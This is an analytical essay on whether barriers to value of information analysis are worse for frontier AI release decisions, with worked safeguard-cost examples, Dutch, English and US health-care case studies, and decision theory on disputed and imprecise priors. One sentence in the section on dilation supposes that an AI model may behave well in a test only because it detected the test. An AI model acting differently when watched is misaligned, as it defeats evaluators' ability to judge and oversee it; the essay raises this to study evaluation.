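# Are the barriers to value of information analysis worse for frontier AI risk decisions?

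## What value of information analysis calculates and why it is seldom used

Value of information (VOI) analysis is a method from decision theory that calculates how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before making it. The result is in the same unit as the stakes (money, lives, years of healthy life), so analysts can compare it with the cost of the study that would supply the information. Health economists know the method best and use it to decide, for instance, whether a health service should pay for a new drug now or wait for another trial. Engineers also apply it to inspecting structures, and ecologists to protecting threatened species.

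Few organisations use value of information analysis for real decisions. Even in health care it is "a long way from being standard use", according to Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues in *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*. Are the obstacles worse for decisions about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time? Developers and governments run evaluations to test what these models can do, tend to do, or will do once someone gets round their safeguards. They don't have enough people or time to run every possible evaluation, so they have to choose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends choosing the experiments with the highest value of information, which is sensible if someone can calculate that value.

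### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it as it stands or first add heavier safeguards, such as closer monitoring and tighter limits on who gets access. The model is either dangerous or harmless, and the developer doesn't know which. The probability that it is dangerous is p, the heavier safeguards cost C, and they prevent a loss of L if the model is dangerous.

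Let p = 0.05, C = 40 and L = 1,000, with C and L in any unit of money. These figures are illustrative and chosen to keep the arithmetic short. Nobody has estimated them for a real model.

| | Model dangerous (5%) | Model harmless (95%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it stands | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Add safeguards | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Best action for the true state | 40 | 0 | 2 |

The 5% is the developer's prior, the probability it assigns to danger before seeing any new evidence. On that prior, releasing the model as it stands costs 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 on average. Safeguards cost 40 either way, so the developer should add them. The two options break even when pL = C, that is, when p = C/L = 0.04. The precaution is worth its cost only when the probability of danger is above this threshold probability.

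Several otherwise dissimilar fields use the same rule. Forecasters call C/L the cost-loss ratio, and in *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) a user takes protective action whenever the forecast probability of dangerous heat exceeds it. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's version for doctors, in which treatment is the precaution and disease is the danger. The example closest to the release decision is an engineering case in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou, 2021). Failure of a system would cost 100 million and replacing it would cost 1 million, so the threshold is 1%. Because the probability of failure is 0.74%, the owner should leave the system alone.

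Straub and colleagues assume that replacement removes the danger entirely, though they concede in a footnote that it doesn't. The release example likewise assumes that safeguards remove the danger entirely. If they prevented only four-fifths of the loss, the threshold would be 40/800 = 0.05 and the developer would be indifferent.

Now suppose the developer could find out for certain whether the model is dangerous. It would pay 40 in the 5% of cases where the answer is yes and nothing in the rest, for an average cost of 2. The saving is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), the VOI of removing all uncertainty about the decision:

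EVPI = min(pL, C) − pC = 40 − 2 = 38.

One can also calculate this number from regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best action for the true state of the world. A developer that adds safeguards has no regret if the model is dangerous and a regret of 40 if it is harmless. The probability that it is harmless is 0.95, so the expected regret is 0.95 × 40 = 38. The EVPI is therefore the expected regret of the best choice available today. Health economists also read it this way. *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention*, which evaluates a programme for new British university students, reports an EVPI of £39 per person and describes it as the "opportunity loss" of deciding now. The total is £18.3 million for a year's intake of about 465,000 students.

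No study of the release decision can be worth more than the EVPI of 38, so a developer can reject any evaluation that costs more than that without estimating its accuracy.

Usually a study addresses only one of the things a decision-maker is unsure about. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the VOI of removing all uncertainty about a single input. To see it in the example, split the danger in two. Say the model is dangerous only if it has some harmful capability (probability 0.1) and the ordinary protections fail to contain it (probability 0.5, independently), which gives 0.05 again. If the developer learns whether the capability is there, it adds safeguards a tenth of the time, for an average cost of 4 and an EVPPI of 36. If it learns instead whether the protections hold, it adds safeguards half the time, for an average cost of 20 and an EVPPI of 20. The capability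 question should come first. (The two values add up to more than 38, because either answer alone can settle the matter. EVPPIs are not slices of a cake.)

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose an evaluation has a sensitivity of 0.9, meaning that it flags 90% of dangerous models, and a specificity of 0.8, meaning that it clears 80% of harmless ones. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the VOI of one particular, imperfect study or test like this. It takes four steps:

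- The test flags the model with probability 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235.
- After a flag, the probability of danger is 0.045/0.235, or about 19%. That is above the 4% threshold, so the developer adds safeguards and pays 40.
- The test clears the model with probability 0.765. The probability of danger is then 0.005/0.765, or about 0.7%. That is below the threshold, so the developer releases the model as it stands.
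- The expected cost of acting on the test is 0.235 × 40 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 9.4 + 5 = 14.4.

The best the developer could do without the test was 40, so the EVSI is 25.6, about two-thirds of the EVPI. The developer should run the test if it costs 10, for a net gain of 15.6, but skip it and add the safeguards straight away if it costs 30.

About four in five flagged models are harmless, but the developer should still add safeguards when a model is flagged, because missing a danger is 25 times as bad as taking a needless precaution.

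All of the 25.6 comes from clear results, which spare the developer the expense of safeguards. A flag changes nothing, because the developer was going to add safeguards anyway. If the prior were 3%, release would be the default, and only flags would have value.

The value of information can be measured in units other than money. *Beyond expected values* (2023) analyzes whether to move frogs to a new site that may carry a disease. Without a test, the best policy is to leave the frogs where they are, with an expected population of 100. A disease test with a sensitivity of 0.73 and a specificity of 0.94 would raise the expected population by 10.4 frogs.

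### Information that cannot change the choice

If the evaluation caught only 30% of dangerous models, with specificity still at 0.8, a clear result would lower the probability of danger from 5% to 4.4%. That is still above the threshold, so the developer would add safeguards whatever the result, and the EVSI would be zero. If the developer instead released every model the test cleared, it would lose 43.2 on average, compared with 40 if it ignored the test.

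A test result can move the developer's probability in the right direction by the right amount and still have no value for the decision. If every possible result leads to the same action, the consequences are the same as if nobody had run the test. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a traffic policy that a government will adopt only if it averts more than 500 strokes a year. If current evidence points to fewer than 500, the government will keep the status quo. Perfect knowledge would change that decision only if the true figure were above 500, and its value would then be the excess over 500.

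The value of a test also depends on the prior, so even a good test can be worthless. If the prior is raised to 30%, a clear result from the original evaluation, with its sensitivity of 0.9, still leaves a 5.1% probability of danger, and the safeguards are applied whatever the result. Repeating the calculation for other priors shows that this evaluation has value only when the prior is between roughly 0.9% and 25%. Below that range, even a flag doesn't raise the probability of danger enough to justify the safeguards, and above it, even a clear result doesn't lower the probability enough to forgo them.

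An input can also be quite uncertain and still not be worth studying. If the loss L could be anywhere from 900 to 1,100, then pL lies between 45 and 55. This is always more than the 40 that safeguards cost, so learning L would not change the decision, and its EVPPI is zero.

Scientists tend to find this irritating. *Science and Decisions* (2009), a US National Research Council report on environmental risk assessment, gives a hypothetical example comparing a small survey of how many businesses still use a nearly obsolete technology with a large, well-designed scientific study. For a decision about banning the technology, the survey could easily be worth more. The report adds that VOI applies narrowly to one decision and does not measure scientific merit. An AI evaluation result that leaves this month's release unchanged may still inform a regulator or the design of the next model, but the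 analysis will miss that value unless somebody includes those decisions in it.

### The usual barriers

Four lines of arithmetic can rank evaluations, but few people do the calculation because an analyst normally has to work hard to get the inputs. The release example started with all of them.

A value of information (VOI) analysis first needs a decision model. In *Value of Information*, Minelli and Baio (2015) say that a medical analysis needs a statistical model of all the unknown quantities, an economic model of costs and benefits, a rule for choosing, and an analysis of how uncertainty affects all of these. The National Research Council's committee pointed out that nobody can attempt a VOI analysis without an explicit list of options.

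The model also needs explicit utilities, so someone has to put every outcome that matters on one scale. British health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its quality, and typically value each one gained at about £20,000 to £30,000. In US environmental regulation, people could not agree on what values to use for health outcomes, according to a review that the committee quotes.

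Computation used to be a serious obstacle. The EVSI of a realistic model is an average inside an average, because the analyst has to solve the decision again for every result the study might produce. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues call brute-force calculation prohibitive in general, but they show how to replace it with a regression on a single set of simulated cases, and they provide free software. Work on the problem continues in *The Last Expectation* (2026), which studies how to sample measurement outcomes in decisions with the same structure as the release example, a cost of acting plus a cost of failure times its probability.

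Analysts are scarce. The committee observed that very few technical staff or decision-makers had encountered this kind of analysis, and it expected training to be a heavy burden.

Timing is a barrier because building a model takes time, running a study takes more, and many decisions can't wait for either.

The last barrier is political. To do the calculation, an organisation must write down how much harm it would accept to save a given amount of money, and critics can quote that figure for years. The Overcoming Bias post *Decision Theory Remains Neglected* makes a related argument, that business executives avoid decision theory because looser frameworks leave them "wiggle room" to justify whatever suits them. This is a plausible guess about their motives.

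Minelli and Baio, however, wrote in 2015 that there were "no real barriers" left to wider use of VOI in setting research priorities, citing free software, faster methods and better dissemination. These address the computational problem well and the shortage of analysts partly, but they don't help people agree on utilities or face political criticism. Andronis reviewed how funders choose health research and found neither VOI nor its main rival, which estimates the future payback of a study, in formal use.

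### What "worse" would mean for frontier AI

Five features of frontier AI might aggravate these barriers.

Developers replace their models quickly, and attackers and defenders adapt to what the new ones can do, so a finding about one model soon loses relevance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current risk models describe one attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time, while real attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

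A test has to fit inside the decision window, the time between when a model can be tested and when someone makes a decision about it, and that window is short.

There is no agreed measure of catastrophic loss. Estimating L in the formula requires an exchange rate between deaths and dollars, and a measure of how much worse 50,000 deaths are than 50. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but this threshold only determines which events count.

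Probabilities are disputed, partly because AI catastrophes have no track record. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is deeper, because many possible harms are "not only unobserved but unanticipated", so analysts can't list the events they would assign probabilities to.

Analysts are also scarce. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that meaningful estimates need experts in a risk domain, such as biology or cybersecurity, who also know enough about AI, and that such people are even rarer than domain experts.

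Most of these complaints have counterparts in other fields. The National Research Council's committee, writing about chemicals and pollution, listed unresolved uncertainty, decisions that can't wait, conflicting values and a lack of feedback as ordinary conditions of the work. A barrier is therefore worse for AI only if it is higher than in the fields where VOI is already hard to use. "Worse" can also mean three different things.

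One barrier is that the inputs are harder to get. The release example needed a prior, a cost, a loss, a sensitivity and a specificity, and the difficulty of getting the last two is perhaps the least obvious. Medical researchers measure a test's sensitivity on patients whose disease they can confirm by other means. Doing the same for an evaluation meant to catch catastrophically dangerous models would require a collection of models already known to be catastrophically dangerous. Nobody has one, so researchers must build stand-ins or rely on expert judgement.

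Another is that the answer is less stable, so that reasonable changes to the inputs overturn the recommendation. An input can be hard to estimate without making the answer unstable. In the release example, safeguards are the best choice once the loss L exceeds 800, and the EVPI is then 38 whether L is 1,000 or a million. So a developer that can't estimate the loss from a catastrophe, but is sure it exceeds 800, still knows the most it should pay for perfect information. The EVSI, however, falls as L rises, because each dangerous model that passes the test does more harm, and it reaches zero when L is 6,120.

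Changes to the prior also have uneven effects. Lowering it from 5% to 3% changes the best action without a test from safeguards to release, but the evaluation is still worth 18.2, so a developer who could buy it for 10 should still do so. If the prior rises to 30%, the evaluation is worth nothing. Whether disagreement among experts matters therefore depends on where their estimates fall and what the analysis is for. Jackson, Raman and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, which can produce very different figures for expected damage and still rank countermeasures in the same order.

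The third is that the answer arrives too late. An evaluation that takes six weeks has an EVSI of zero for a release in four weeks, however sensitive it is, unless the developer is willing to wait. In that case, the loss from waiting must be subtracted from the 25.6. The VOI analysis can also take too long. If building the decision model takes longer than running the evaluation, the developer would do better to run the evaluation.

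## Interviews and case studies from health care

Health economists already have most of the inputs assumed in the release example. They can measure benefit in QALYs, draw on many published models, download free software and hire people who know how to use it. If they still seldom use VOI, missing inputs can't be the only barrier, and the others probably exist in AI companies too.

### Drug reimbursement in the Netherlands

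By the early 2010s, the Dutch authorities had a policy unusually well suited to VOI analysis. They paid provisionally for hospital drugs that had added therapeutic value and cost more than €2.5 million a year. Researchers then collected more data for four years, mainly through patient registries, before the authorities decided whether to keep paying. A VOI analysis at the outset could have estimated whether four more years of data were worth having, and which data to collect. A Dutch research team checked five cases published in 2013 and 2014 and found no VOI analysis in any of them.

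The team held three focus groups in 2014 to find out why, one with 13 researchers, one with five policy makers, and one with seven people from drug companies. Each lasted two hours and opened with a short talk on VOI because most participants had little experience of it.

Participants in every group complained that the study with the highest calculated value often cannot be run. A rare disease has too few patients for a trial, and once every patient takes the new drug, no one is left to randomise. Registries are an awkward substitute because clinicians have to collect the data and existing registries are hard to add to.

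The researchers also worried about structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether a model is set up correctly, as opposed to whether its numbers are right. An analyst who varies only the numbers can get a precise value for the wrong question. Policy makers pointed out that the models left out how doctors would actually prescribe. The company representatives wanted to know who would pay for the extra research. They also doubted, with some reason, that policy makers could interpret the results. They described a case in which decision-makers received a VOI analysis and then ignored it when deciding on further research.

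To express VOI in money, an analyst has to know the threshold, which is how much the health service will pay for a QALY. The Netherlands had no official threshold, and both researchers and companies said they needed one. The research team thought this was only partly true, because an analyst can report the VOI without an official figure if it hardly changes across the plausible range of thresholds. Someone has to choose a threshold only if the VOI varies widely within that range.

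As remedies, participants asked for guidelines on when and how to do a VOI analysis, and the companies wanted an agreed limit on what each party would spend on research. Researchers and companies wanted policy makers to commit to accepting the results, even if they showed that more research was not worth the money. Everyone agreed that some decisions don't need VOI, for instance when a drug is so expensive for what it does that no likely finding would make it cost-effective. They agreed on little beyond that, and some policy makers feared that nobody would do VOI if it were optional.

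The team found these 25 people through its own professional networks and asked why they didn't use VOI, which most of them had barely tried. They can report that the calculations are slow and the results hard to read, but their answers don't show how much more anyone would use VOI if those problems were fixed.

### A screening decision observed from the inside

Grimm and colleagues studied the causes more directly by following a decision as it happened. The Dutch breast-screening programme was weighing digital mammography against tomosynthesis, a newer technique that produces a three-dimensional image of the breast. The researchers attended the steering committee's meetings, met the analysts regularly and listed whatever hindered the use of VOI. They organised the list using an established model of how innovations spread, then presented it at a workshop of patient representatives, clinicians,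 regulators, policy advisers, researchers and people from industry.

Workshop participants agreed on five groups of barriers, of which only the first is about the method: the characteristics of VOI analysis itself, the attitudes of stakeholders, the skills and knowledge of analysts and policy makers, the readiness of the system, and implementation within the organisation.

The researchers also observed barriers that arose before VOI analysis, in formulating the objective of the assessment, building the economic model and assessing uncertainty more generally. Faster software doesn't help a committee that hasn't decided what its assessment is for. Grimm and colleagues therefore propose organisational change, knowledge transfer and cultural change as well as tools. They had not yet tried these remedies on a real assessment, and they had observed only one decision, again in the Netherlands.

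### Making VOI compulsory, and delivering it on time

England has long had a conventional range for the value of a QALY, so it offers a check on the Dutch complaint about thresholds. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* examined cancer drug appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on what to buy. It found little evidence that VOI supported the decisions, even though NICE's own methods guide outlines frameworks that recommend it. So a threshold doesn't seem to be enough to get VOI used, though the committees may have reasoned along these lines without using the vocabulary, and the published documents condense their discussions.

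In *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, Grimm, Glynn and colleagues compared Australia, Canada, England and Wales, the Netherlands and Norway, and reported in November 2024 that only the Netherlands required VOI in submissions to its assessment agency. The requirement began in October 2024, ten years after the policy makers in the focus group said they feared that an optional method would not be used.

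The team reviewed the literature and completed a questionnaire for each jurisdiction from public documents, consultations with agencies and its own experience. It found barriers in stakeholders' attitudes and knowledge, in the analysis and in the assessment process, much like those in the breast-screening study. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two studies share a lead author and the second drew on a network of VOI specialists. But the roadmap extends the evidence beyond one country, and it distinguishes three uses of VOI for an agency: assessing the risk of a decision, identifying what drives that risk, and evaluating research.

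Requiring a VOI analysis ensures that someone does it, but the analysis may not change any decisions. The best evidence on whether it does comes from a pilot in the United States. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, worked with SWOG, a large cancer-trials network whose executive committee decides which proposals go forward for federal funding. For nine proposals between February 2015 and December 2016, they built a deliberately simple model, calculated the VOI and presented it to the committee. Members scored each proposal before and after seeing the figure.

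This removed several of the barriers that the Dutch participants had named. The analysts finished within the short gap between a proposal's last statistical check and the committee's review. They also trained the committee members. None of those who answered the final survey had known much about VOI beforehand, and two-thirds of them rated their knowledge as moderate or high afterwards.

Scores changed for eight of the nine proposals, six of them in the direction the VOI estimate supported. The proposal with by far the highest estimated value, about $16 billion for a trial in cancers of unknown primary origin, had the worst initial score, and its score did not change. No recommendation switched between approval and rejection, so by VOI's own standard the nine analyses had no value for that choice. They might have had some value under a fixed budget, because the ranking of the proposals changed.

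Among committee members, 42% supported adding VOI to the review, 41% were neutral and 17% were opposed. Some investigators objected early on that the method penalized them for testing expensive drugs, and the analysts reported a purely clinical value alongside the full one.

Committees may have good reasons for holding back. Andronis (2015), in *Analytic approaches for research priority-setting*, points out that research funders care about things VOI calculations omit, such as equity and building research capacity, and that multiplying benefit by the number of patients puts rare diseases at a disadvantage. Funders also can't easily check whether past VOI estimates were right, because they would have to wait years for a study's benefits to appear and then separate them from the effects of other changes.

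### Epidemics, or speed without AI

Frontier AI combines a new subject with short deadlines, so it is hard to tell which of the two causes a difficulty. COVID-19 helps separate them because it also imposed short deadlines, but in health care, where analysts already knew how to do VOI.

The first VOI model for COVID-19 came too late to inform the emergency authorisation of tocilizumab, an antibody that dampens inflammation in hospitalised patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it on 24 June 2021, and the first preprint of such a model appeared about nine months later, in March 2022, according to *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2024). *Emerging Therapies for COVID-19* (Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2022) found more value in immediately approving five therapies, including tocilizumab, than in demanding further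 trials.

*Value of information analysis for pandemic response* (Eze, Geard and colleagues, 2023) examined how many intensive-care beds a Pacific island settlement of 450,000 people should buy at the start of the pandemic. It found that learning how severe cases were had the highest value, followed by learning how many people each case infects, and that learning how infectious children were had no value. A health ministry could have used this ranking in early 2020, but the paper came out in May 2023, as an illustrative case.

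Dijk and colleagues (2024) reconstructed which decision VOI analysis would have supported as results came in from each trial of antibody treatments, using only the evidence and hospital forecasts available at the time. On 9 January 2021, that decision would have been to give the drugs to patients while running another trial. The FDA still restricted them to research at that point, which the researchers estimated was worse by about $16 billion. Across the whole period, they estimated that the largest loss from following VOI was $2 billion, while the largest from relying on the statistical significance of the pooled trials was $269 billion.

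Those figures are biased in favor of VOI. The authors measured every approach against a VOI analysis done with hindsight, and they concede that this makes VOI's better result something of a self-fulfilling prophecy. They also did not account for the time it takes to build the model.

The reconstruction is better evidence about how stable VOI recommendations are. In January 2021 the forecasts implied around 670,000 further hospital admissions, while the figures used with hindsight total more than 3.6 million. VOI analysis led to the same recommendation with either figure, though the larger one justified a bigger trial. Later in the sequence, forecast errors changed the recommendation from use alongside another trial to approval with no further research.

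Decision modelling can go much faster than this. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, recruited 16 modelling groups at the end of May 2020 to compare four rules for reopening workplaces in a typical US county. First results were due on 15 June and second-round results on 12 July, with a discussion in between to clear up misunderstandings, such as counting the days of closure from different starting dates. The median group spent 64 working hours on it. The predicted numbers of infections varied enormously, but the models mostly ranked the four rules in the same order.

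The project did not include a VOI calculation, which the authors mention as a possible addition. They did look for any uncertainty that would reverse the choice between the rules, which is essentially VOI reasoning, and said that such an uncertainty would have become a top research priority. The project helped prepare a later collaboration, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which completed 13 rounds in just over a year and repeated its emergency projections for the Omicron variant within little more than two weeks. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from assembling people and building the first model, and much less from running it again.

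A finished report can also arrive late. Asare, Abassah-Konadu and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to the application of Health Technology Assessment (HTA) results*, interviewed seven people involved in Ghana's COVID-19 vaccination about a cost analysis that had little influence on the vaccination effort. One said that "the country was running ahead of the recommendations". Ghana's guidelines allow 37 to 77 weeks for a full assessment and 6 to 18 for a rapid one. The same system had worked well enough at a normal pace, when an assessment of treatments for high blood pressure informed the national treatment guidelines and the list of medicines that insurance covers.

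There were other differences besides speed. The government wanted to know which vaccine to choose, but the report estimated the cost of deploying them. Politicians wanted to show that they were acting, and the person asked about publication wasn't sure the report was ever posted on the ministry's website. The report was also not a VOI analysis. Seven interviews are too few to tell whether a prompt report would have been used.

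### Which barriers carry over to frontier AI

Nobody seems to have run comparable interviews about VOI with AI developers or government testing institutes. We therefore have to infer how far the health care findings apply to them from the differences between the two kinds of decisions.

The organisational barriers should be much the same for frontier AI, because they don't depend on the technology. A release committee can be as unfamiliar with VOI as SWOG's was, as vague about its objective as a screening programme, and as free to ignore an analysis it didn't ask for. Decision-makers also faced short deadlines in the pandemic, and such deadlines may be easier to manage in AI. A developer faces a similar release decision with every new AI model, so it could build a decision model once and update it, much as the Scenario Modeling Hub did.

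AI plausibly makes other barriers worse. Dutch officials had no official price for a QALY, but analysts could test a plausible range of prices. AI analysts would first have to agree on a unit to price. Structural uncertainty in a drug model usually concerns which treatments to compare or which medical events to include, whereas an AI risk model may leave out the catastrophic outcome itself. Old estimates are also harder to check when the loss they concern has never occurred. Carlson and colleagues assumed that the findings of a cancer trial would stay relevant for ten years, which few people would assume of a test on one AI model. A shorter useful life lowers a study's value because the study informs fewer later decisions.

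Some of these barriers are lower for frontier AI. Collecting data under the Dutch policy took four years, and trials have to recruit patients. Many AI evaluations are software that a developer can run in days without having to find patients with rare conditions, though tests with human volunteers take longer. A developer can also apply a safeguard to every user of a model it hosts, whereas Dutch policy makers worried about how doctors would prescribe.

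There are also fewer people to persuade in frontier AI, where a developer often commissions the evaluation, reads the result and makes the release decision itself. By contrast, Dijk and colleagues note that the FDA approves drugs but doesn't necessarily decide which research to fund or what goes into treatment guidelines.

That last advantage has a drawback, because the developer may bear only a small part of the loss. In the release example, suppose that a tenth of the 1,000 falls on the developer and the rest on other people. Releasing the model as it is now costs the developer 5 on average, and the safeguards cost 40, so it releases the model as it is. Perfect information is worth 3 to the developer, compared with 38 when it counted the whole loss. The value of the imperfect evaluation falls from 25.6 to zero, because even after a flag the developer's own expected loss is only about 19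 and it would still release the model. The company representatives in the Dutch focus group had asked whose perspective a VOI analysis should take, and in this example the answer determines whether the evaluation has any value.

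## Theory: disputed probabilities and no agreed measure of catastrophe

Even a developer that counts everyone's losses has to put numbers on them. People disagree about the probability of a real AI catastrophe by factors of a hundred or more, and they have no common unit for the loss. These problems are better treated separately than as a single reason to give up on VOI, because they affect the calculation differently and the lack of a common unit does less harm than one might expect.

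### Why the size of the loss often drops out

In the release example, the EVPI equalled the expected regret of the best action available today. This holds for any decision. Write cost(a, s) for what action a costs in state s, and best(s) for the lowest cost that any action could achieve in that state. Without more information, the developer picks the action with the lowest expected cost. With perfect information, it pays best(s) whatever s turns out to be. So

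EVPI = min over a of E[cost(a, s)] − E[best(s)].

The last term is the same for every action, so it can go inside the minimum:

EVPI = min over a of E[cost(a, s) − best(s)] = min over a of E[regret(a, s)].

The EVPI is therefore the smallest expected regret of any action. The expected regret of any one action is an upper bound on the EVPI, so an analyst can calculate a bound using whichever action is easiest to work with.

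Safeguards that fully prevent the catastrophe cost C in every state. No action has a negative cost, so the regret of adding safeguards is at most C. The EVPI is therefore also at most C, however large the loss L is. The exact expected regret is (1 − p)C, or 38 in the release example.

The most the developer can gain from knowing the truth is the cost of safeguards it would have adopted but didn't need. That cost is usually measured in money, so calculating this maximum doesn't require putting a monetary value on a death.

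The ceiling holds even if the precaution works imperfectly. Suppose safeguards prevent only four-fifths of a large loss and the developer has no better option. Safeguards are still the best action if the model is dangerous, so the regret from using them in that state is zero.

The ceiling disappears when every available action could turn out to be a terrible mistake. One way this happens is that no option protects against all the dangers. Suppose there are two separate dangers, each with a probability of 2.5%, and the developer has time to add only one of two safeguards, at a cost of 40. If L is 100,000, adding either safeguard has an expected cost of 2,540. Perfect information would reduce that to 2, so the EVPI is 2,538, and it grows more or less in proportion to L. (If no option helps against any danger, the EVPI is zero, because the developer can't do anything with the answer.)

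The precaution may also bring catastrophic risks of its own. Holding a model back might let a less careful rival get there first. Suppose releasing the model has a 5% chance of leading to the loss of 100,000, and holding it back has a separate 1% chance of doing so. The expected loss is 40 + 1,000 = 1,040 from holding back and 5,000 from releasing. With perfect information it is 2 again, so the EVPI is 1,038.

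The lack of an agreed measure of catastrophe therefore matters most when there is no safe fallback. A developer deciding whether to release one more model can probably fall back on keeping the old one in service. A government deciding whether to halt development nationwide is much less likely to have a safe fallback, so the value of information for its decision depends on how bad the catastrophe would be.

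### Two people with different priors

EVPI also changes if the loss is fixed and the prior varies. In a forecasting study described later, sceptical participants gave a probability of roughly 0.12% and concerned participants roughly 20%. With L at 1,000, EVPI is 1.2 − 0.048, or about 1.15, under the sceptical prior and 40 − 8 = 32 under the concerned one, about 28 times as much.

If the loss is 100 times larger, the sceptic's EVPI rises to about 39.95, while the worried forecaster's stays at 32. The gap nearly closes, and the sceptic would now pay more for perfect information.

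| | Prior 0.12% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|
| EVPI, loss of 1,000 | 1.15 | 32 |
| EVPI, loss of 100,000 | 39.95 | 32 |
| EVSI of the evaluation, loss of 1,000 | 0 | 6.4 |
| EVSI of the evaluation, loss of 100,000 | 20.0 | 0 |

The order reverses because the sceptic's decision changes. When L is 1,000, the threshold probability is 4%, so the sceptic releases the model and the worried forecaster adds safeguards. Perfect information then helps the sceptic only if the model is dangerous, which the sceptic thinks is unlikely. When L is 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.04%, below both priors, so both add safeguards. Perfect information can then only save them the 40 for safeguards if the model turns out to be safe. The sceptic puts the chance of that at 99.88%, and the worried forecaster puts it at 80%.

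So for very large losses, disputed probabilities hardly affect the most that anyone should pay for perfect information. This is good news for VOI, but it doesn't extend to imperfect information. The lower half of the table shows the original imperfect evaluation from the release example. It is worth something only to the worried forecaster when L is 1,000, and only to the sceptic when L is 100,000, because at that loss the worried forecaster would keep the safeguards even after a clear result. The evaluation would have to catch more than 99.87% of dangerous models to change the worried forecaster's decision.

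An analyst does better to calculate the value of information separately for each prior than to average the two. The average is about 10%, and with L at 1,000 it gives an EVPI of 36, which is higher than the EVPI under either person's own prior. If an evaluation is worth more than it costs under both priors, the two people can buy it without settling their disagreement.

### When free information has negative value

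In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative expected value for someone with a single prior. The sceptic and the worried forecaster should therefore both accept a free evaluation, even if one of them expects to learn nothing useful from it.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why the theorem holds. Someone who ignores a test has to pick one action and take its average outcome over all possible results. Someone who looks at the test can pick the best action for each result and then take the average. They could still pick the same action every time, so looking can't leave them worse off on average, and it leaves them better off if some result would change their choice.

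The theorem applies only if the information doesn't change the outcomes and the person updates correctly. A free evaluation would fail the first condition if attackers could learn from its published results how to misuse the model. On the second, Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* shows that someone who isn't certain they will update correctly may be rationally required to turn down free and relevant evidence. In the release example, a developer that knows it would treat every clear result from the weaker evaluation as permission to release should decline the test.

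Good's theorem also assumes that the decision-maker has one prior. A developer that has read both forecasts might see no good reason to choose between them, and so not settle on any single probability. Philosophers model such a decision-maker with a set of priors, which it needs a rule for acting on. A common cautious rule is to judge each action by its expected outcome under the prior least favourable to that action, and choose the action that does best.

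A wide set of priors is not a problem in itself. With L at 1,000 and priors ranging from 0.12% to 20%, the least favourable prior is 20%, so the cautious developer values perfect information at 32 and the imperfect evaluation at 6.4, as the worried forecaster does.

The trouble comes from dilation, where new evidence makes a precise probability vague whatever the evidence is. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this loss of precision conflicts with Good's result. Bradley and Steele illustrate it with two urns, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You may bet on black, winning 3 if you are right and losing 1 if wrong.

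Before you know which urn the coin toss selected, the probability of black is exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1 on average. Once you learn which urn it was, the probability could be anything from zero to one, because either urn might hold no black marbles or only black marbles. The bet's average value could then be anywhere from −1 to 3, so under the cautious rule you would refuse it. Because you can predict that refusal, you would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn it was.

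The release decision can go wrong in the same way. Suppose everyone agrees the probability of danger is 3%, so the developer would release the model at an expected cost of 30. A free test comes out red or blue with equal probability. One colour means the probability of danger is 6% and the other means it is zero, but nobody knows which is which, and the developer won't guess. After either colour, the probability could be as high as 6%, which would make the expected cost of release 60, so the cautious developer adds safeguards at a cost of 40. That is 10 more than the expected cost without the test, so the EVSI is −10.

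This problem could arise in practice. If a model behaves well throughout a test, the evaluators may not know whether it is harmless or behaved well only because it detected the test.

Anyone who is sure which colour is the bad sign would want the test. They would add safeguards after that colour and release after the other, for an average loss of 20, which is 10 less than without the test. Two people who were sure of opposite answers would each value the test at 10 if each could act alone. But if they sat on a committee that adds safeguards whenever either member wants to, both would expect it to add safeguards after either colour, and they should agree to refuse the test. Bradley and Steele describe a similar committee, whose members each know that they won't control its later choices. A release committee whose members all have firm opinions can therefore avoid evidence, much as one undecided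 person would.

How serious this is depends on the decision rule. Bradley and Steele report that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that people with imprecise probabilities may in effect pay to avoid free evidence. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such people are sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an action only if another one does better on every prior in the set. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, though it does allow it. But the rule also gives the analyst a vaguer answer. In the red and blue example, it allows the developer either to release or to add safeguards after either colour, so the value of the test could be anywhere from −20 to 10.

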